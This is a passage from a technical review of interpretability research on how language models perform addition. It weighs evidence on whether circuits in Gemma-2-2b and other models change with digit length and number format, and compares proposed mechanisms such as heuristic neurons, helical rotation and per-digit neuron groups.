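Sun measured accuracy again, with 1,000 problems per subtask. In the table, the rows give the number of digits in the first number, the columns give the number of digits in the second, and the entries are percentages of correct answers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 95 | 90 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 75 | 71 |
| **2** | 95 | 94 | 85 | 69 | 58 | 47 | 43 | 29 |
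| **3** | 93 | 86 | 88 | 80 | 63 | 41 | 35 | 33 |
| **4** | 93 | 81 | 79 | 85 | 69 | 47 | 20 | 28 |
| **5** | 90 | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 | 44 | 24 | 7 |
| **6** | 85 | 70 | 63 | 58 | 60 | 67 | 22 | 7 |
| **7** | 78 | 62 | 49 | 34 | 28 | 28 | 48 | 7 |
| **8** | 69 | 43 | 34 | 31 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 22 |

The model does better with the longer number first in 23 of the 28 pairs of subtasks that differ only in order. Averaged over all 28 pairs, its accuracy is about 8 points higher with the longer number first. The gap exceeds 20 points in three pairs and is largest between 6+2, where the model gets 70% right, and 2+6, where it gets 47%. With 1,000 problems per subtask, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points. Some pairs show almost no effect, such as 8+1 (69%) and 1+8 (71%).

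The model is also more accurate when the two numbers are equally long. It gets 48% of 7+7-digit sums right but only 28% of 7+6 and 22% of 6+7, even though 7+7 sums have more digits to add.

Sun interprets the effect of order as a failure to use commutativity, since swapping the numbers changes both the accuracy and the circuit.

The accuracy gap alone shows that the model's answers don't fully respect commutativity. The difference in circuits is weaker evidence. Most of the answer's digits come from the first number in an 8+2 sum and from the second in a 2+8 sum, so the model has to retrieve them from different places in the text, even if it then adds them in the same way. A model could also have a separate circuit for each order and still get every sum right.

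The argument about associativity is similar. Associativity, (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*), lets a person regroup a long sum into short ones, with some help from commutativity:

$$43 + 25 = (40 + 3) + (20 + 5) = (40 + 20) + (3 + 5)$$

An 8+2 sum therefore breaks down into an 8+1 sum and a 1+1 sum, so Sun expects a model that reuses its circuits to lose accuracy gradually. But accuracy drops from 69% to 43% between 8+1 and 8+2, which are in different clusters, and from 67% to 22% between 6+6 and 6+7. Sun concludes that the model doesn't reuse its circuits systematically across clusters, though it probably does within them, where accuracy falls more smoothly.

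However, a model can learn every one-digit sum and still add the wrong digits together. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a small model trained on every possible sum of two two-digit numbers, which covers all 200 cases that can arise in a single column (ten digits times ten digits, with or without a carry). The model still failed on three-digit sums, so missing digit rules can't fully explain the failure. Such a model can even fail on numbers from its training data when the layout changes.

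Something similar could explain the effect of order in Gemma-2-2b. Bie and colleagues found that in many of the wrong answers from larger models, the model had shifted one number relative to the other. In every model except GPT-5, the shift nearly always made the first number too long. They suggest this is because people usually write the longer number first. Gemma 3 27B, a newer and larger relative of Gemma-2-2b, typically shifted the number by one digit. On 43 + 251,617, this would turn 43 into 430 and give 252,047 instead of 251,660.

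If Gemma-2-2b has the same tendency, it could use one method for all sums and make more mistakes when the first number is shorter. Numbers of equal length would probably be easiest for it to line up. This is a guess because Bie and colleagues didn't test Gemma-2-2b and used pairs of numbers of the same length, up to 100 digits each. Sun recorded only whether each answer was exactly right, but the wrong answers would show how often the model had shifted a number.

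### The effect of longer answers

There is another way for circuits to differ when the method stays the same. Gemma-2 writes one digit per token, so the answer to a 4+4 sum takes four or five tokens and the answer to an 8+8 sum takes eight or nine. Both studies combined the effects on all these tokens into one score per component. Sun and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the correct digits, while Sun added up the KL divergences:

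$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(P[t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i}] \;\|\; P^{\text{do}}[t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i}]\big)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *tᵢ* is the *i*-th digit of the answer, and *t\**₍<ᵢ₎ is the correct digits before it. *P* gives the model's normal probabilities, and *P*ᵈᵒ gives its probabilities after the researcher disrupts an edge. The researcher supplies the correct earlier digits at every step, so a mistake on one digit doesn't affect the measurement of later digits.

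Now suppose that the model uses the same method for each type of digit (first, middle or last) in every sum, and only the number of middle digits changes. The scores below are invented.

| Edge | First digit | Each middle digit | Last digit | Total, four-digit answer | Total, eight-digit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
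| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

In four-digit answers, edges 1 and 3 have the highest totals because the first and last digits make up half of the answer. Eight-digit answers have six middle digits, so edges 2 and 4 have the highest totals instead. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of totals is −0.6, and circuits made of the top two edges for each length would share no edges. Averages would give the same result, because dividing by the length doesn't change the ranking.

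*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 8B. For example, one neuron in the units group responds when the second number ends in 2. Llama 3 8B has to work on all three digits at once, whereas Gemma-2-2b might reuse the same neurons for each digit.

This problem mostly affects comparisons between sums whose answers differ in length, such as 4+4 and 8+8. It can't explain the difference between 8+2 and 2+8, whose answers have the same length. It also can't explain why 2+2 and 8+8 are in the same cluster, or why 7+7 and 2+7 are not.

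But the sums also differ in how many columns the model has to add. In 43,215,618 + 25 = 43,215,643, the first six digits of the answer match those of the first number. Once the model has checked that no carry reaches them, it can copy them and add only the last two columns. In an 8+8 sum it has to add all eight columns, and in an 8+7 sum all but one. In a 2+8 sum it can also copy six digits, but from the second number.

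If the model does column addition this way, it would mix copying and adding differently in each of Sun's clusters. Equal-digit sums need no copying, and sums with a one-digit difference need very little. Leading-heavy sums need several digits copied from the first number, and trailing-heavy sums need several copied from the second. In sums such as 8+1, the model can copy nearly every digit. This would explain why the clusters depend on the difference in length, even if the model always adds two digits in the same way.

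Nobody has tested this explanation, but doing so wouldn't require a new technique. The formula above already has a separate term for each digit, so researchers could compute a circuit for each digit. They could then check whether the edges that produce the last digit in 4+4 sums also produce it in 8+8 sums, and whether the edges that add the tens in 8+2 sums also add them in 8+8 sums. If so, a large part of the apparent instability would come from averaging over the answer's digits.

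### The missing baseline

Whether a correlation of 0.6 is low depends on how well two circuits for the same subtask agree when they come from separate batches of problems. Neither study reports this for addition. Sun split one dataset at random and compared the resulting circuits, but used sports questions and larger models.

The baseline could greatly change how to interpret the correlation of 0.6 between 8+8 and 8+2. If two batches of 8+8 sums gave soft circuits with a correlation of 0.95, 0.6 would be a large drop. If the two batches had a correlation of only 0.7, most of the gap between 0.6 and a perfect correlation would be noise.

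Work on other tasks suggests we should expect a fair amount of noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied three tasks in three models, randomly resampling the same data 100 times and using EAP-IG to find a new circuit for each resample. The circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.56, and they were less consistent in the two models with about a billion parameters than in GPT-2 small. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8.

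These numbers don't carry over directly to Sun's rankings. Many of their circuits had only a few dozen edges, so a handful of borderline edges could change the overlap a lot. Sun's rankings include thousands of edges with tiny effects, whose order may be largely random. In both cases, noise makes circuits look more different than they are.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the clusters, because random errors wouldn't sort the subtasks by the difference in their lengths. The baseline would show how large the differences between clusters are, and it would only require several batches of problems per subtask. CEAP, Wu and colleagues' proposed refinement, might also help, since in their tests its circuits were at least as consistent as those from EAP-IG.

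Differences between circuits are also hard to interpret on subtasks where the model nearly always fails. It gets 3% of 8+6 sums right, so a circuit for 8+6 describes how the model produces mostly wrong answers. That circuit could differ from the one for 2+2 because the model fails to track the digits, not because it has a second method for adding them.

### No algorithm for any group

Neither study worked out the procedure the model uses for any group of sums. Sun and colleagues write that the algorithm in each phase still has to be reverse engineered. They know which heads are influential in equal-digit sums, for instance, but not what head 12.4 reads or passes on. Their suggestions about memorized answers and recursive calls are hypotheses based on where the heads are.

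Neither study reports how faithful its circuits are, so it's unclear whether the top 10% of heads or the top 200 edges could do the sums without the rest of the model. Neither study tested a circuit from one group on the sums of another either, although Bayat Makou and colleagues have used this kind of test to see whether different circuits are interchangeable. If the equal-digit circuit could also solve 8+2 sums, it would be hard to argue that the model needs a separate algorithm for them.

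Together, the two studies give good evidence that Gemma-2-2b uses its components differently depending on the relative lengths of the two numbers, but much weaker evidence that it uses different algorithms.

### Other models

No one appears to have published a replication of the full comparison, with circuits for all 64 subtasks, in another language model. Sun lists the small number of models and tasks as a limitation of the work.

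Other models besides Gemma-2-2b may have the accuracy gap. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, cites earlier work in which other large models gave different answers to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*. That work examined the models' answers but not their circuits.

Models trained only on arithmetic can be much more uniform. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 27 accurate small models, some trained on addition and some on both addition and subtraction. An automated search found the same basic circuit in all of them. In a five-digit addition model, 48 of the 152 nodes were enough to keep 94% of the accuracy, while a random set of the same size kept none. But the paper compares separately trained models, so it doesn't show whether a single model trained on ordinary text uses the same circuit for numbers of every length.

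The closest thing to a replication involves a much larger model and no circuits at all. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed that models fail at long, repetitive tasks because small errors in attention accumulate. They derived a formula for the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c*:

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\, \gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

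Here *r* is a noise rate per token, *q* is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one, Γ is the gamma function, and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The curve stays near 1 for short tasks and then falls smoothly.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and it usually fitted well. The clear exception was ordinary addition in Gemini 2.5 Pro, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. The formula assumes that the method stays the same, so they suspected that the model was using different algorithms for different lengths. They then wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into a list of digits and follow fixed steps. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy followed the formula's curve.

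One would expect this if the model had been switching algorithms before. But the formula could also fail for other reasons, and besides changing the algorithm, the new prompt made the model write out every intermediate result. All three models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so any switch could have happened in that text while the circuits stayed the same.

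## Which algorithms models use to add

To show that a model has switched algorithms, a researcher has to name at least two algorithms and identify which sums the model solves with each. The studies of Gemma-2-2b did not do this. Researchers have proposed four main procedures for other models. Most of the evidence for these procedures comes from sums in which each number is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step.

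### Moving the numbers and adding them

Before a model can add two numbers, it has to bring them together at the position where it will write the answer. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) separates this step from the arithmetic by patching activations between prompts with different numbers. In one version of the test the answer changes too, and in the other it stays the same, as when 36 + 59 becomes 41 + 54. A component that carries the numbers should have a large effect in both versions, while a component that carries the answer should have one only in the first. At the last token, the MLPs in the middle and late layers had a large effect in the first version and a much smaller one in the second. The paper concludes that attention brings the numbers to the last position and that these MLPs turn them into the answer.

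*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found the same division of labour in Llama 3 8B. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from one position, such as the first number, to the last position. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the model's activations only at the last position and from layer 16 onwards. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, an older open model with 448 attention heads. Patching just 20 heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly moved the two numbers, five helped write out the answer near the end, and four did some of each.

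Not all models divide the work this way. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a study of GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on arithmetic, in which the MLPs estimated the size of the answer and the attention layers did the modular part, such as finding whether the answer was odd or even. Still, a difference in the late MLPs is usually better evidence of a change in how the model does the arithmetic than a difference in the attention heads.

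### Heuristic neurons

Each MLP in Llama 3 8B has about 14,000 neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the information at its position, uses it to scale a fixed list of numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream. This raises the scores of some answers and lowers those of others.

Nikankin and colleagues examined which problems activate each neuron and which answers it promotes. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Many neurons, called heuristic neurons, responded to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it promotes the answers in that range.

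The table shows how four of them could single out the answer to 36 + 59. The patterns resemble those in the study, but the scores are invented.

| Pattern | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum between 90 and 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum divisible by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First number in the 30s, second in the 50s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

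Each pattern also fits some wrong answers, but only 95 fits all four. Without the neuron for odd sums, 95 would still have the highest total, but without the last neuron it would tie with 105.

Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could still do arithmetic when they kept about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer and replaced the other neurons' activations in those layers with averages. They matched 91% of the neurons they kept to at least one type of pattern. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. Accuracy fell much further when they disabled neurons of several types that fitted a given problem. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

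They also looked at why the model fails on some problems. On average, these problems matched more heuristic neurons than the problems it solved, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. That can happen without the model using a different method.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", made up of neurons that each detect a pattern, rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorization. There is strong evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but it's less clear that the models use no algorithm, because an algorithm's parts can also look like pattern detectors when examined one at a time. For example, a neuron for sums that end in 5 would also be useful in column addition.

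### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for such a procedure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using numbers from 0 to 99. They started with how the models represent a number *a*, and found that a few simple functions of *a* describe much of it:

$$a, \quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first term places the number on a line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle, where positions repeat every *T* numbers. On the circle with *T* = 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a helical representation.

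A model can then add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle:

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| *T* = 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| *T* = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| *T* = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The position on the line rules out 195. The largest circle could then identify 95 without the other three, but neighbouring answers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would be enough to give 94 or 96. Neighbouring answers are 36° apart on the circle with *T* = 10 and on opposite sides of the smallest circle.

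In GPT-J, the proposed procedure has four steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a corrupted sum and patched in a representation of the correct first number. The real activation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. A reconstruction from only the nine functions above raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms.

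The evidence is weakest for step 3, where the addition happens. Combining two angles requires multiplication, as in the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. They also found weaker evidence for a helix of the sum in Llama-3.1-8B, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses together.

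GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it treats three-digit numbers differently. Its method of addition might change there too, but the study restricted its sums to numbers below 100, so it doesn't show whether the model still uses rotation beyond that point.

### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Their method, from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLPs with an approximation built from 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traces how these features influence one another on a single prompt. The researchers then tested the result by changing the same features in the original model.

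Researchers found that a model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for a number near 36 plus a number near 60 activate features for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. Its feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

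The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 leads to the same answer. The model doesn't need a separate step for the carry, because the estimate already includes it. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described schoolbook addition, with a 1 carried from the units to the tens. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence about which algorithm it used.

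The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model thus reuses the same arithmetic for very different inputs, though it must use other features to work out what to add.

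Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Their work shows that one model has these paths and reuses at least one of them, but it does not show that every two-digit sum depends on them equally.

### A group of neurons for each digit

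*Modular Arithmetic* describes groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds. These groups suggest another procedure, in which the model adds each column separately and combines the results.

The main test swaps the activations of one group of neurons between two sums. The model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578 and 261 + 512 with 773. If the units neurons receive their activations from the second sum while the model works on the first, the answer should become 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, such swaps changed only the intended digit 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates in Llama 3 70B were lower, between 15% and 33.5%.

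These groups are much larger than the set of heuristic neurons. In Llama 3 8B, they included about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, compared with the roughly 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The difference probably has to do with how the neurons were selected. *Modular Arithmetic* picks neurons whose activity distinguishes one digit pair from another, and many neurons could do that without contributing much to the answer.

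The groups don't seem to handle carries. When the units neurons in 347 + 231 received activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model shifted mostly towards 572, which leaves out the carry, and much less towards 582, which includes it. So in 36 + 59, the units group would give 5 and the tens group 8, and another part of the model would have to raise the 8 to 9.

Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2b, writes one digit at a time. Just before it wrote the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer, 70 to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer were sensitive to the hundreds. The group sensitive to the tens was large in only a few layers, perhaps because the model was checking for a carry, and no neurons met the threshold for sensitivity to the units. This fits the idea that a Gemma model reuses one method for every digit of the answer.

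### How the accounts fit together

The four procedures may be less different than they look. In a small exploratory look at the highest-scoring neurons, *Modular Arithmetic* found that heuristic neurons tended to belong to the digit group that matches their heuristic. For example, a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group, and one for even answers was in the units group.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model added 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converted 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of twelve months. When the researchers patched the intermediate result from month questions into ordinary sums, the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month.

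The addition was traced largely to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 responds to sums at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same interval write to the same circle, and their outputs add up to a vector pointing to the answer's position on it.

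Viewed alone, one of these neurons would probably be called a heuristic neuron. For instance, one is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. As a group, the neurons combine the two numbers on circles, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. At least in this model, heuristic neurons and rotation can be two descriptions of the same process. The circle with an interval of 10 also provides the last digit, while circles with longer intervals give a rougher position. This division resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

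When only the 28 neurons remained active in that layer, most of the new errors were in sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with longer intervals. If so, larger sums depend on extra neurons that smaller sums hardly need, even though the procedure is the same. Someone comparing circuits could mistake this for a change of algorithm. The study covers one model and numbers up to 100, so it doesn't settle how models add longer numbers.

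Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied longer sums by having Qwen3-4B, an open Chinese model, add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model adds each column and separately estimates the carry from everything to its right. For a given column, the estimate is

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

where *rⱼ* is the sum of the digits *j* columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, as it should be in 651.

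If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, it will make mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. In the hundreds column, for example, Φ is 0.99 for 499 + 500, which produces no carry, and 1.00 for 499 + 501, which does. Wen and colleagues found that errors were concentrated near whole numbers and that most were off by one. One group of sums could therefore be harder than another because it contains more sums where Φ is near a whole number.

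The procedure a model learns also depends on its training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition develop circular representations of numbers when they have to write the answer in several tokens. When the answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and the representations vary with the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights.

Small models trained only on arithmetic can come closer to the schoolbook method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, fully verified the algorithm one such model uses to add numbers of a fixed length. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found small models that used some attention heads to add pairs of digits and others to apply the carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*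 (2026) describes an explicit carry in a small model trained on multiplication. It argues that this result doesn't contradict the findings on heuristics, because the training data of large language models never forced them to carry systematically.

### Clock and Pizza

The idea that networks add by rotation comes from small networks trained only on modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 is 1. The Clock and Pizza procedures that Zhong and colleagues compared both start by placing the numbers on a circle.

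- The Clock adds the angles. Ten is at 300° and three is at 90°, so the total is 390°. This is the same as 30°, the position of 1.
- The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies on a line through the centre that crosses the rim at half past twelve and half past six. So do the halfway points for 0 + 1 and 5 + 8, which also give 1. Each answer has its own line, and the network finds the line nearest to the point.

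The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, as 1 and 7 are, the halfway point is at the centre, where all the lines meet. The scores show this. For a candidate answer *c* and a circle with frequency *w*, they are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

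The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks to zero when *a* and *b* are opposite. Zhong and colleagues could tell which procedure a network used by checking whether the correct answer's score depended on *a* − *b*.

*The Clock and the Pizza* also found that wider networks, which represent each token with a longer list of numbers, needed more attention before the Clock replaced the Pizza. Its explanation is that the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can easily produce. Since this change happens between separately trained networks, it isn't evidence that one network changes procedure from one prompt to the next.

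One Pizza network used several circles at once, each with its own set of nearly opposite pairs. It got 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle left and 91.4% with three, so different sums depended on different circles, although every circle worked in the same way.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. In networks that use either one, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several clusters together leave only one. This is a reason to treat the Clock and the Pizza as a single algorithm, since they differ only in how each cluster computes its part.

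### What counts as a switch

The number of algorithms a model uses depends on how detailed the description is. In the least detailed description, a model uses the same algorithm on every prompt, because it always multiplies its inputs by the same weights. In the most detailed, it uses different algorithms for any two sums that activate different neurons. Under either description, saying that a model switches algorithms would be uninformative.

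Schoolbook addition is the easy case, since it repeats one step and a model could reuse the same components for every column.

Looking up answers in a table is also a single procedure, since every sum is solved by finding the entry for its two numbers. But each entry is independent, so a correct entry for 36 + 59 doesn't help with 37 + 59. If a network stored the entries in different neurons, it could solve two sums by the same procedure using circuits that share very little. Such a network would fail on every sum outside its table.

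A bag of heuristics falls somewhere between these two. Going from sums near 95 to sums near 160 would activate different neurons for size, but the neurons for odd and even sums could stay the same, and the model would still add up the neurons' effects. It seems odd to call this a new algorithm. "Switch" would be a better word if the model recalled some answers whole and worked out others by rotation, because only rotation would involve intermediate steps. Even this distinction would be a matter of degree if both methods ran in parallel on every sum, with recall contributing most of the answer to 2 + 5 and very little to 36 + 59.

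Researchers can test claims about a model's algorithm by changing its intermediate steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats an algorithm as a causal model, which has to predict what would happen if one of its steps gave a different result. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of adding three numbers. Suppose a network adds the first two numbers and then the third. If researchers run it on 1 + 2 + 3 but patch in the partial sum 4 + 5 = 9 from a run on 4 + 5 + 6, it should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If no patch has this effect, the network probably isn't using that partial sum.

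Pîslar and Magliacane (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, allow for a network using different procedures on different inputs. They assign each input to one of several simple causal models and check how well each model predicts the effects of patches. In GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on two toy tasks, the combination described the network more accurately than a single causal model did. However, the more inputs the causal models had to explain, the less faithful the explanation became. A better fit from several models doesn't prove that the network switches procedures, because a more flexible description tends to fit better even if it doesn't. The evidence for switching is stronger if a particular intermediate step controls the answer for one group of inputs and has no effect for another.

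Feucht and colleagues ran a test of this kind by patching between months and numbers, and showed that both tasks used the same intermediate sum. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test for the clusters of sums in Gemma-2-2b, which would patch the sum of one column from an 8+8 problem into an 8+2 problem.

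## The same sum in numerals, words, code and other languages

Writing a sum in another format, unlike making it longer, leaves the problem the same. If a model solves "44 + 22" but fails "forty-four plus twenty-two", harder arithmetic can't be the reason.

There are two main explanations for such a failure. The model might use a different circuit for sums in words, one that is worse at adding. Or it might use the same circuit but give it bad inputs, for example because it hasn't converted "forty-four" to 44 by the time it starts to add. The same neurons would then do the adding, but with activations that lead to a wrong answer. Only the first explanation would mean that the model has a separate method for words.

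### Accuracy and overlap in 13 models

The broadest comparison comes from de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 2,000 problems to 13 open models from six families, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, joined by plus or minus signs, and half of the problems needed a carry. The models saw each one in four formats, after one solved example in the same format:

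- 44 + 22 =
- forty-four plus twenty-two equals
- cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a
- quarantaquattro più ventidue fa

They found a circuit for each format by using attribution patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the operator, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They scored every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt and took the top 1% as the circuit.

Most attribution patching measures the effect on the correct answer. In Italian, where the models were nearly always wrong, this would find the neurons that could have produced the right answer instead of the neurons the model was using. De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers, right or wrong. If *ŷ* is its answer to the original prompt *x* and *ŷ′* its answer to the prompt *x′* with the signs flipped, its preference on any prompt *z* is

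$$m(z) = \log P(\hat{y} \mid z) - \log P(\hat{y}' \mid z)$$

They rescaled this preference to be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the flipped one, so scores from different formats are comparable.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with the numeral circuit | Share of each circuit in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
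| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The last column gives the fraction of each circuit's neurons that also belong to the other circuit, which is 2*J*/(1 + *J*) for two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of *J*. With an overlap of 0.145, the numeral and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of 1% would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is about 14 times what is expected by chance, though most of the neurons in each circuit are still different.

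The formats with more overlap were also easier for the models, and this order was the same in every model. Across the 13 models, those with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian. With so few models, the Italian correlation could be chance. These correlations don't show that overlap causes accuracy, because a more capable model might have more of both. For instance, four of the 13 are Qwen-3 models of different sizes.

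### Predicting which problems a model will get right

A comparison of problems within one model avoids this objection. For each problem in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeral circuit. They call the total the problem's loading:

$$\text{loading}(i) = \sum_{u \in S} \text{attrib}_u(i)$$

Here *i* is the problem, *S* is the numeral circuit, and attrib is a neuron's score on that problem. If the circuit had three neurons, with scores of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the loading would be 0.45. By the straight-line estimate that attribution patching uses, these neurons would account for 45% of the model's preference for its answer to the original prompt over its answer to the flipped one.

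The models answered problems with a higher loading correctly more often. The correlation was moderate, with medians of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian, and it was significant in 12, 11 and 9 of the 13 models respectively. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low, but the models were still often wrong when it was high. Using the numeral circuit thus seems necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient, since the model can still misread a number or fail to put the result into words.

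Failure is therefore easier to predict than success, though partly because it is so common. A typical model fails 93% of the Italian problems, so always predicting failure would be right 93% of the time without looking inside the model. The difference in predictability is more informative in English, where the typical model solves over a third of the problems.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also patched the numeral circuit directly. They ran the model on the flipped prompt, gave these neurons their activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original preference returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch restored more of that preference on problems the model had solved than on problems it had not. Random neurons from the same layers predicted accuracy much less well.

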